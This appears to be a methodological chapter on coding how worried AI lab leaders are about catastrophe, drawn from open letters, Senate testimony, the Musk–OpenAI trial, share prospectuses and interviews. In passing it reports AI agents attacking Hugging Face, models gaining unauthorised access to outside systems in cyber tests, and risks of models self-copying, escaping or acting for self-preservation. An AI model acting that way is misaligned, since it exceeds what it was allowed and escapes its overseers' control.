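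Each sentence added to an open letter gives some people a reason not to sign. The Center for AI Safety kept its statement short partly because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted to show how many experts took those risks seriously. Brevity helps build a coalition, but it makes the list of signatories a poor guide to how worried each one is. The same statement can be signed by a leader who thinks extinction is a remote possibility that deserves more research and by one who expects it within a decade.

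*Pacing the Frontier* has the same limitation, even though it is longer. Akrolsmir's copy includes both Amodei and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Amodei's company in protest about six weeks later. The optional comments show some of the differences between signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote more mildly of "the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories (about 6%) left a comment. If a leader left one, a coder should score it separately, because it contains far more information than the signature.

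### How far a signature should move the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the leader is concerned than if the leader is not. For signatures, it depends on how often concerned and unconcerned leaders would sign. Nobody knows those rates, so the ones below are invented to show how the inference works.

Suppose 70% of concerned leaders and 20% of unconcerned leaders would sign a letter, and a researcher who hasn't seen the list thinks a leader is equally likely to be concerned or unconcerned. A signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5, which raises the probability that the leader is concerned from 50% to 3.5 ÷ 4.5 = 78%. A missing signature has a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375, which lowers that probability from 50% to 0.375 ÷ 1.375 = 27%.

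If only half of each group are invited and free to sign, the signing rates fall to 35% and 10%. Their ratio is still 3.5, so the chance that a signer is concerned is still 78%. But the ratio for a missing signature is now 0.65 ÷ 0.90 = 0.72, and the chance that a non-signer is concerned rises to 42%. That is close to the researcher's initial 50% because many non-signers never had the choice.

Organisers probably don't invite people at random. If they approached 80% of concerned leaders and 20% of unconcerned ones, the signing rates would be 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% and 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. A signature would then raise the probability that a leader is concerned to 93%. Most of that gain would come from the organisers' knowledge of who was worried. They may have learned this from the same interviews the researcher is coding, in which case using both the signature and the interviews would count the same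 evidence twice.

| Invented case | Concerned leaders who sign | Unconcerned leaders who sign | Chance a signer is concerned | Chance a non-signer is concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asked and free to sign | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |
| Half of each group asked and free | 35% | 10% | 78% | 42% |
| Organisers favour the concerned | 56% | 4% | 93% | 31% |
| Social pressure on the unconcerned | 70% | 50% | 58% | 38% |

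These calculations estimate whether a leader is worried, not the leader's P(doom). A researcher who defines "concerned" as a P(doom) above 10% would need different rates from one who sets the threshold at 1%.

### Other reasons to sign, or not to

The last case in the table applies when a leader gains something by signing, such as a better reputation. A chief executive who is not especially worried might sign to look responsible, or to make the company's technology seem powerful. When the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy.

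Peers can have a similar effect. Once the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed, staying off the list could have made another chief executive look careless. Employees face pressure too. Of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, 533 (47%) came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. That may reflect stronger concern at Anthropic, but its chief executive had signed as well, so staff there had less to lose by signing. Comparing the four companies would also require knowing how many people each employs and how many of them saw the letter.

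Lawyers and employers, by contrast, discourage people from signing. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in another letter that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing their concerns, and six of them signed anonymously, The Hill reported. Two years later, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, or 24%, withheld their names. Chief executives have no manager, but they answer to boards and investors. Their lawyers may not want a signed statement that the product could kill everyone to come up in a later lawsuit.

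A leader may also agree with most of a letter and object to part of it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting open-weights models, whose files anyone can download and run. Three days later, as Willison describes, it published its own position and denied ever having advocated a ban on such models. It was worried about authoritarian governments and about misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A researcher who looked only at the missing signature might have concluded that Anthropic wanted a ban. When a non-signer gives reasons, a coder should record those reasons instead of inferring a belief from the missing signature.

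Rivalry can lead lab leaders to sign a letter or to refuse. A lab that is behind may welcome a pause that stops the leader, or reject one that would lock in the leader's advantage. This makes Zhang's signature on the superintelligence statement hard to interpret. He endorsed a stronger demand than any Amodei has signed, yet the Future of Life Institute finds that Z.ai's corporate communications don't mention extreme risks. He may be deeply worried, but a worldwide ban would also have stopped richer American competitors from reaching superintelligence first.

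### Letters as test items

Counting signatures gives Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Zhang one point each, although they signed three very different texts. Psychologists who design exams deal with a similar problem by estimating each question's difficulty, and a researcher could do the same for letters. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of signing equal the person's level of concern minus the letter's difficulty.

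Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the extinction statement has a difficulty of −1 and the pause letter a difficulty of 3. A mildly concerned leader has a score of 1 and a strongly concerned leader a score of 3. The mildly concerned leader's log-odds of signing the extinction statement are 1 − (−1) = 2, a probability of 88%. The researcher starts by assuming that a given leader is equally likely to be either type.

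| | Extinction statement | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly concerned leader signs | 88% | 12% |
| Strongly concerned leader signs | 98% | 50% |
| Chance that a signer is strongly concerned | 53% | 81% |
| Chance that a non-signer is strongly concerned | 13% | 36% |

Leaders with mild concern and leaders with strong concern would both tend to sign the easy text, so a signature reveals little about which kind a leader is. Refusing to sign it is informative if the leader had a free choice. For the hard text, signing is more informative than refusing. Ideally, the set would include letters ranging from easy to sign to hard to sign, so that the point where each leader stopped signing showed how worried they were.

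The real signatures don't fit that pattern. In the model, signing only the pause letter is about 55 times less likely than signing only the extinction statement (e⁴ ≈ 55), however concerned the person is. Yet Musk is listed only on the pause letter. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, also signed it and was missing from the extinction statement at its launch, The Decoder reported. Something besides concern, such as policy views or who received an invitation, affected who signed, and a single-scale model can't represent that.

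There are also far too few leaders and letters to fit the model reliably. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement, while Musk and Zuckerberg are not listed. If those five were a random sample of lab heads, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would sign would run from 15% to 95%, so the statement's difficulty could be almost anything. The standard way of fitting the model also fails for anyone who signed nothing, such as Zuckerberg. Lowering his score always improves the fit, so his estimated concern would be minus infinity. Adding an assumption about how concerned leaders usually are would give a finite number, but that number would depend mostly on the assumption.

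Estimates of how hard each letter is to sign wouldn't apply to lab leaders if they were based on thousands of ordinary signatories. A professor gives up nothing by calling for a ban on superintelligence, but a chief executive would be calling for a ban on the company's own goal. For leaders, the table of individual signatures is more useful than any score calculated from it.

### Replies to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

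Amodei came closer to putting one question to every lab leader with his public essay of 12 September 2026, and journalists collected the replies within days. He argued for slowing down because AI was becoming better able to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Those statements belong in his profile under timing and solvability, with a note that the damage he described for that period falls well short of extinction.

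His plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to extend coordination to authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

The replies below come from *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express, except for Zuckerberg's, which comes from *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026).

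| Leader | General response | Outside evaluators | Coordination between labs | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | Would match Anthropic | Wants shared standards without waiting for legislation | None |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Hassabis | "the direction is correct", details need work | Not mentioned | Proposed an industry-wide standards body | None |
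| Nadella | Backed the proposals, but wants AI's benefits to spread faster | In favour | Wants mechanisms that are "more than just talk" | None |
| Zuckerberg | Each lab should decide when to slow down | In favour | Implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary | None |

Hassabis had stepped down as head of Google DeepMind five weeks earlier, so his reply should be recorded under his new role. The Indian Express includes no reply from his successor, Kavukcuoglu, so Kavukcuoglu's cell should stay empty.

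Leaders who say "agreed" can mean very different commitments. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman accepted the evaluators, while Musk's three-word reply could refer to the danger, the plan or both. The replies also weren't independent. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk responded on the day of publication, so everyone who answered later could see that two of Amodei's main rivals had backed him.

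In the passages Mathur quotes, Zuckerberg replied with an argument about incentives. He said that customers won't use agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm they cause. He also said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same. He urged labs to put most of their computing power into products instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", which overlaps with the first of Amodei's worries. His reply is still easy to miscode as indifference to risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should run as fast as they can.

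Zuckerberg's disagreement with Amodei was therefore mostly about the remedy. Competition might prevent a catastrophe caused by defects that customers notice and courts punish, but liability would come too late to prevent one caused by a sudden loss of control. His answer suggests he has the more gradual kind of harm in mind, but he didn't say so, and it doesn't show how likely he thinks a sudden loss of control is.

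Commercial interests could explain some of the replies even if the leaders' beliefs did not differ. Karpf (2026) accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei might be sincere, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the big labs' request to coordinate as "a cartel by any other name". Musk rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Meta had the most to gain from carrying on, since its Muse models were about to catch up. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that they had done so by 13 October, and thought Meta's refusal had ended any hope of a coordinated slowdown.

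The commercial explanation fits Hassabis less well. Analysts had just described Google as falling behind, and a company that is behind would normally want to catch up before anyone slowed down. His support is therefore somewhat better evidence of concern than Amodei's own call, although it was vague and didn't oblige Google to slow anything. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose 80% of concerned leaders and 60% of unconcerned ones would have publicly agreed with Amodei that month. Agreement would raise a 50% probability of concern only to 57%, and Zuckerberg's disagreement would lower it to 33%.

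## Reading testimony, court evidence and investor filings

Lab leaders can be prosecuted or sued for lying in a Senate hearing, a courtroom or a share prospectus, whereas they face no penalty for a short online post agreeing with something they privately reject. These records therefore deserve some extra weight, but the threat of punishment does more to stop leaders from lying than to make them volunteer what they think.

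### What an oath adds

In the United States, a witness who knowingly lies under oath about something material can go to prison for up to five years. Lying to Congress is generally a crime even without an oath. A direct answer to a direct question in either setting is better evidence than the same words on a podcast.

A witness can mislead people without lying. In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned the perjury conviction of Samuel Bronston, a film producer. A lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing had asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston replied, truthfully, that his company had once had one. He didn't mention that he had also had a personal account. The Court held that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. A chief executive whom a senator asks about extinction can likewise answer truthfully about jobs, and unless somebody repeats the question,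 the transcript won't show what the executive believes about extinction.

It is also hard to prove that someone lied about a belief. To convict a leader who testified to a 5% risk while privately believing 30%, prosecutors would need something like a message in which he gave the higher figure. Vague testimony is even safer for the witness, since almost anyone could truthfully swear that AI carries serious risks.

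The words may not be the leader's own, either. Staff often draft a witness's opening statement, and lawyers rehearse likely questions with the witness. Law firms draft much of a prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that Wilson Sonsini was working on Anthropic's share offering, and Cooley and Wachtell on OpenAI's.

### Coding the question with the answer

The procedure below works for hearings and trials.

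1. Start from the official transcript, and add the written testimony and any written answers the witness sent afterwards.
2. Mark each passage as prepared (written in advance), prompted (a first answer to a question), follow-up (an answer after someone has challenged or repeated the question) or volunteered (something the question didn't call for).
3. Alongside the question, record who asked it and whose side they were on.
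4. Code the question first, listing any harm, cause or probability that it supplied. Then code the answer only for what the witness added or plainly accepted.
5. Record whether the witness answered fully, answered in part, changed the subject or had a legal reason not to answer.
6. Report the results for each type of passage separately.

Prepared remarks best show what the company wants on the record. Answers to follow-up questions tend to reveal more about the individual leader, who has already tried the easiest evasion without success. A leader who volunteers a warning wanted to raise the subject, though perhaps only because it helped their case.

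### Altman before the Senate in May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, testified alongside him.

Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which he called his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. The warning was about human survival, not jobs, but Altman didn't correct him. He replied that the effect on jobs was hard to predict, that he expected better jobs to follow, and that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

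Marcus told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways. He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

| Passage | Type | Harm the questioner supplied | What Altman added | Code |
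|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Prepared | None | AI creates "serious risks" | Unstated |
| Reply to Blumenthal | Prompted | A threat to humanity's existence, reinterpreted as job losses | Effect on jobs uncertain, probably good in the end | Other: economic disruption; worst fear not answered |
| Reply after Marcus spoke | Follow-up | None | "significant harm to the world", in many possible ways | Unstated; severity high but undefined |
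| Reply to Senator John Kennedy | Prompted | AI killing everyone | A licensing agency, and tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape | Misalignment; no severity or probability |

A coder who read only the first reply to Blumenthal would have recorded Altman as mildly concerned about employment. Marcus's intervention established that Altman feared something much larger, but Altman still didn't give a cause or a probability, or use the word "extinction". Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. He evidently thought the subject deserved public attention, so his silence about it to Blumenthal is poor evidence that it didn't worry him. Perhaps he didn't want to contradict the chairman, or thought the word "extinction" would dominate the news coverage.

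Kennedy's question is easy to miscode. He asked the witnesses to assume that some people in AI might use it, deliberately or not, to kill everyone, and then asked which reforms they would propose. Altman responded with reforms, including a test for models that copy themselves, which suggests he took loss of control seriously. But Kennedy introduced the extinction scenario, so it belongs in the column for questions.

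### Later Senate testimony

Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. His prepared remarks focused on biological weapons. He said Anthropic had spent six months studying the danger with outside experts and had found that AI tools could supply some of the missing steps in making a weapon, though unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to supply them all, which would let many more people carry out large attacks. In his written testimony, he listed threats to humanity as a whole among the longer-term risks.

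This is far more specific than anything Altman said in May. It includes a cause (misuse), a time frame and a probability expressed in words. But Amodei had prepared it, so it is also a statement of Anthropic's position, and the probability concerns what AI will be able to do, not whether anyone will carry out an attack. His prepared remarks contained no estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe, but he gave one of 10% to 25% on a podcast that October.

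Coders can also check specific testimony against later events. In October 2026 Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Such assistance falls short of supplying every missing step, but it is the kind of progress Amodei had forecast, which suggests that his warning to senators was more than rhetoric.

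At a Senate hearing in 2023, Altman proposed an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. On 8 May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" for the United States to require government approval before companies released powerful models. This reversal belongs in the policy column, because he may have changed his mind about regulators or Chinese competition rather than about the risk. He was also answering different questions, since the 2023 hearing was about rules for AI and the later one, whose title began "Winning the AI Race", was about staying ahead.

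The labs sent staff to the New York City Council hearing in October 2026, so their answers belong in a record of company positions and not in any leader's profile.

### Musk's warnings under oath

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and provided most of its early funding. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and Musk testified for more than seven hours.

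The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, restricted what the jury could hear about catastrophic risk. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Musk's side wanted to question an expert witness about extinction. OpenAI objected, and the judge limited the expert's testimony, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). If Altman or Brockman said little about extinction on the stand, her ruling is enough to explain it, so a coder should treat the gap as missing data.

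Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Musk still raised catastrophic risk when his own lawyer questioned him. He said that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He also told the court that he had "extreme concerns" about AI, and that it would be smarter than any human as soon as 2027. These remarks fill the severity cell in his belief profile but don't include a probability. They fill only part of the timing cell, because 2027 is his date for superhuman AI, not for a catastrophe.

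Musk needed the jury to believe the part about money. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company and, when asked why it wasn't a charity, replied, "For profit companies can be socially beneficial." He gave both this answer and the earlier one about money under oath, and they are hard to reconcile. His fear that AI could kill everyone is better supported, because he had voiced it well before the lawsuit. A coder should record that fear and mark the profit motive as a doubtful cause.

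Before the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued for admitting the extinction evidence by telling Judge Gonzalez Rogers, "We all could die." Because this was a lawyer's argument, it doesn't belong in Musk's row. She answered that it was "ironic" that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company in the same field. The tension is real, but starting xAI doesn't show that Musk was insincere. He testified that he had helped to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and the same motive could lead someone who distrusted the leading lab to start another.

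OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, gave a less flattering account. Axios writes that his questions implied that Musk's safety concerns sharpened "whenever someone else had the wheel". Savitt didn't dispute that advanced AI is dangerous, probably because his own clients had said it was. Both his account and Musk's are consistent with Musk fearing power concentrated in other people's hands, so here too the coder should record whose power the leader fears.

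An oath adds less credibility to accounts of private conversations. Musk testified that he once asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. The same claim appears in Lovely's compilation as hearsay. Musk's testimony is better evidence because he took part in the conversation, but he was using the story to explain why OpenAI existed. The claim should go in Page's row as a secondhand report from an interested witness. Savitt raised a similar problem when he asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that Musk's 2015 meeting with Barack Obama was about AI safety.

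Legal risk can also keep a witness from answering. Musk avoided elaborating on xAI's for-profit status because SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was in a quiet period before selling shares to the public, when securities rules restrict what a company can say. A coder should record that kind of missing answer as withheld for legal reasons, not as an evasion.

### Altman's testimony

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that OpenAI's founders thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence, according to Ruwitch's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In 2017 Musk had wanted complete control of a proposed for-profit arm. Altman said that when the others asked Musk what would happen if he died, Musk replied that maybe he should pass control to his children. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)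 reports that Altman called this a "particularly hair-raising" moment.

The code for Altman's statement is power concentration, with Musk as the person he feared. The statement needs the same caution as Musk's testimony, because it helped Altman's defence. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports his argument that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful. That argument also helped his defence.

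Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty. Former board members testified that they had removed him in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour related to his candour, and Altman conceded that he had not always told the truth in his life. These complaints were about his dealings with colleagues and the board, and they don't show whether he exaggerates the danger of AI or plays it down. Doubts about a leader's honesty are therefore a reason to widen the range in his profile, but not to move it up or down.

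### Emails, texts and a journal

The lawsuit also made public private messages between OpenAI's founders. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement" of their planned lab. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship", and that the structure Musk wanted would allow him to become the dictator. In February 2023, after Altman complained that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt, Musk texted back that "the fate of civilization is at stake".

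These messages are good evidence against the theory that OpenAI's founders invented the danger to sell products, since the company had nothing to sell in 2015. The cause of risk they mention most clearly is concentration of power. The 2017 email also supports Altman's testimony, because two of his colleagues raised the same objection to Musk's plan nine years before the trial. Altman's first email shows how someone could fear AI and still decide to build it. None of the messages includes a probability.

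Private messages can still be sales pitches. Altman wanted Musk's money and support, and Musk was already well known for worrying about AI, so Altman had a reason to stress safety whatever he believed.

Brockman kept his personal journal for himself, so it is the closest thing in the case to an unguarded record. The best-known entries, from 2017, are about money and control. Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. Musk's lawyers used the entries to portray Brockman as greedy, and OpenAI complained that they had taken his words out of context. The entries are nearly useless for a belief profile, because a person can want a billion dollars whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 0% or 50%.

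Lawyers choose exhibits to win the case, so exhibits are a biased sample of what someone wrote. Suppose a founder's archive contains 50 messages about the danger of AI and 50 about money. The opposing side shows the jury 18 messages about money, and the founder's own side shows 6 about danger. Then 75% of the exhibits are about money, compared with 50% of the archive. Ruwitch describes how OpenAI's lawyers similarly used selected texts and emails from Musk to make him look power-hungry.

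Both sides, however, wanted the jury to believe that the founders started OpenAI as a serious attempt to protect humanity from AI. Musk's accusation that the others had abandoned that mission depended on this, and OpenAI said it was still pursuing the mission. Neither side had any reason to look for a 2015 email in which a founder called the danger from AI overblown, so if such an email exists, it probably isn't among the exhibits.

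A coder should record which side introduced each document and read the whole document, because either side could quote only the part that suits it. For example, Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk about a dictatorship and asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation in the same email.

### Why companies list so many risks

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1. The form contains a prospectus with a section on risk factors. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and warned in it of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

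Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* explains that risk factors inform investors but also shield companies from future legal liability. Investors can sue over a registration statement that leaves out something important, but if the company described the danger, it is harder for them to claim they weren't told. Suppose that omitting a warning creates a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion judgment. The expected cost is $1 million, while including it costs almost nothing. A careful lawyer would add the warning whether the executives put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or 20%.

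Companies therefore list many things they don't expect to happen. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* makes this point about SpaceX's risk factors. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

### Why length is a poor measure

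According to Mint, risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing (28%) and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (at most 15%). The contents page of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms the 38, listing the risk factors at page 26 and the next section at page 64. These page shares don't show that Anthropic's leaders are about twice as worried as Musk.

Judging leaders' worry by the length of their company's risk section gives absurd results for other companies. By that measure, the leaders of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, would be 72% as worried as Anthropic's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, which went public in 2012.

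Most of Anthropic's 93 pages cover subjects unrelated to catastrophe, such as its spending commitments, its dependence on a few large customers, local opposition to data centres and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate". The sentence with the phrase about existential risks is 61 words long, less than 0.1% of the risk section.

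The filing's summary of its main risk factors may be a better place to look. US rules require this summary when the risk factors run to more than 15 pages, and limit it to two pages. Lawyers have to choose which risks to include, so a mention of catastrophic risk there is more informative than another ten pages in the full section.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's sentence about existential risks begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic then writes that sufficiently advanced AI "could" pose those risks without appropriate safeguards. It doesn't say who in the company raised the concerns or whether its executives share them. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, a company can be liable for an opinion in its registration statement if the company doesn't actually hold that opinion. Anthropic may have chosen this wording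 partly because reporting other people's concerns avoids that problem.

News reports made the sentence sound more like a confession. ABC News wrote that Anthropic "says its products could pose" an existential risk, but Anthropic was describing sufficiently advanced AI systems in general. The headline *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) mentions only extinction, which is narrower than the filing's phrase.

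The table applies the codebook to the passages that ABC News, Nolan and Mint quote.

| What Anthropic wrote | Code | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", particularly if people misuse or weaponise it, or let it act too autonomously | Misuse; misalignment, doubtful | Other people's concerns; conditional on poor safeguards |
| AI could act harmfully "independently and at scale", for example through misalignment or to preserve itself | Misalignment | Company's own statement: "There is a risk" |
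| Its models have shown abilities that could help people develop weapons | Misuse | Statement of fact about current models |
| AI could "concentrate power and wealth" within and between countries | Power concentration; other: inequality | Company's own statement |
| A serious incident at any lab could bring a backlash and new regulation | No catastrophe code | Risk to the business |

Statements about what has already happened deserve the most weight, because investors can check them and sue if they are false. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. These facts about the models might well affect what Amodei believes, but they don't show what he concluded from them.

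Anthropic also warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. The warning gives a rough idea of severity, although a disaster could bankrupt every insurer without coming close to causing human extinction.

### A filing speaks for the company

Weeks before Anthropic filed its registration statement, The State of AI, a news site, pointed out that officers and directors sign such documents. It argued that talking about existential risk had until then been "unusually cheap" for the company. Amodei's signature makes him legally answerable for the statement, so he presumably accepts that it isn't misleading. But not every sentence is necessarily his opinion, because the text also has to suit the other signatories, the lawyers and the banks selling the shares. Its estimates can only be as precise as all of them will accept.

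SpaceX's filing shows how much a company's text can differ from its leader's views. It was more pessimistic than Musk about data centres in space, which he had called "a no-brainer". SpaceX told investors that they relied on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. On AI, the filing seems to have been less alarming than he was. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) describes warnings about AI laws in Europe, California and New York, and PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes a warning about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in a filing. If that is right, SpaceX's filing contained nothing comparable in May, three weeks after Musk had testified about AI killing everyone.

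Anthropic's filing may also be milder than its leaders' views. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and played down the danger "quite a lot". The filing's sentence about concerns sounds milder than the 25% Amodei gave in 2025 or Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Lawyers' caution can therefore make a filing longer, while the company's wish to reassure investors makes the worst warnings vaguer.

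The founders' letter in the prospectus is slightly closer to a personal statement. The founders write that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", which a coder can record as misuse. But Amodei is one of several authors, and the letter is meant to attract shareholders, so it belongs in a joint row marked as prepared.

Later filings will probably be harder to interpret. Now that Anthropic has warned of existential risks, lawyers for other labs have a precedent to copy and a reason to worry about omitting the warning. A similar sentence in OpenAI's prospectus may only reflect its lawyers at Cooley and Wachtell following Anthropic's example, rather than what OpenAI's leaders believe.

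## Handling statements that shift, hedge or depend on the audience

On 30 July 2026 a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Altman said the odds were "very low" but refused to give a number or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Six weeks later the editor of Fortune asked him about a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. He called it "unacceptable" to take such a risk, Business Standard's *No IPO in 2026, firm to prioritise safety* (2026) reports. A coder who saw only those words would probably conclude that Altman had become much more worried.

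Two statements by one leader can differ for five reasons, and each of them could apply here.

- The leader's belief changed. Between the two interviews OpenAI published its investigation of how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.
- The audience changed. Altman was in Washington to meet lawmakers and officials when TMZ found him, whereas Fortune writes for business people.
- The question changed. TMZ asked how likely extinction was. Fortune asked about a figure other people had given, which invited him to say whether he could tolerate it.
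- The words changed their meaning. By "very low" Altman might have meant one in a thousand in July, and one in twenty after a month of hearing colleagues talk about 10%.
- The difference is chance. He might have picked a milder word on another day, or a coder might have scored one answer too high.

The change of question is enough to explain this case. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully call that very low and a 10% chance unacceptable. Altman declined to give a figure both times. He told Fortune he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026).

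### A model of a coded statement

Suppose a coder scores each answer on a scale of concern from 0, where the leader dismisses the risk, to 4, where the leader treats it as one of the most urgent problems in the world. A simple model of the score is:

coded statement = underlying belief at that date + audience effect + question effect + error

The score is Y = B(t) + A + Q + E, where B(t) is the leader's belief at time t. A is the audience effect, and Q is the effect of the interviewer's question, or of the topic if the leader chose it. E covers everything else, including mistakes by the speaker and the coder.

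No separate term accounts for changes in what words mean, so the coder has to deal with them before scoring, or they will look like changes of belief. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), the interviewer defined AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work. Altman accepted the definition but added that many people have very different ones. Two answers about "the risk from AGI" given years apart may therefore refer to different kinds of AI.

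Each term needs a different comparison.

| To estimate | Compare | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief | Dates | Audience and question |
| Audience effect | Audiences | Question, and date as nearly as possible |
| Question effect | Questions | Audience, and date as nearly as possible |
| Error | The same question asked again soon afterwards, or two coders' scores for one answer | Everything else |

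A researcher with enough answers can estimate all the terms at once by regression. With three kinds of audience, three kinds of question and four years, the model has eight numbers to estimate: one for the baseline, two for audience, two for question and three for year. Twelve answers a year would give 48 in total, which is workable. But the model assumes that each effect stays the same over time, and a leader may grow more careful with investors as a share sale approaches. Giving every combination of audience, question and year its own effect would require 36 estimates, and 48 answers are too few to make them reliable.

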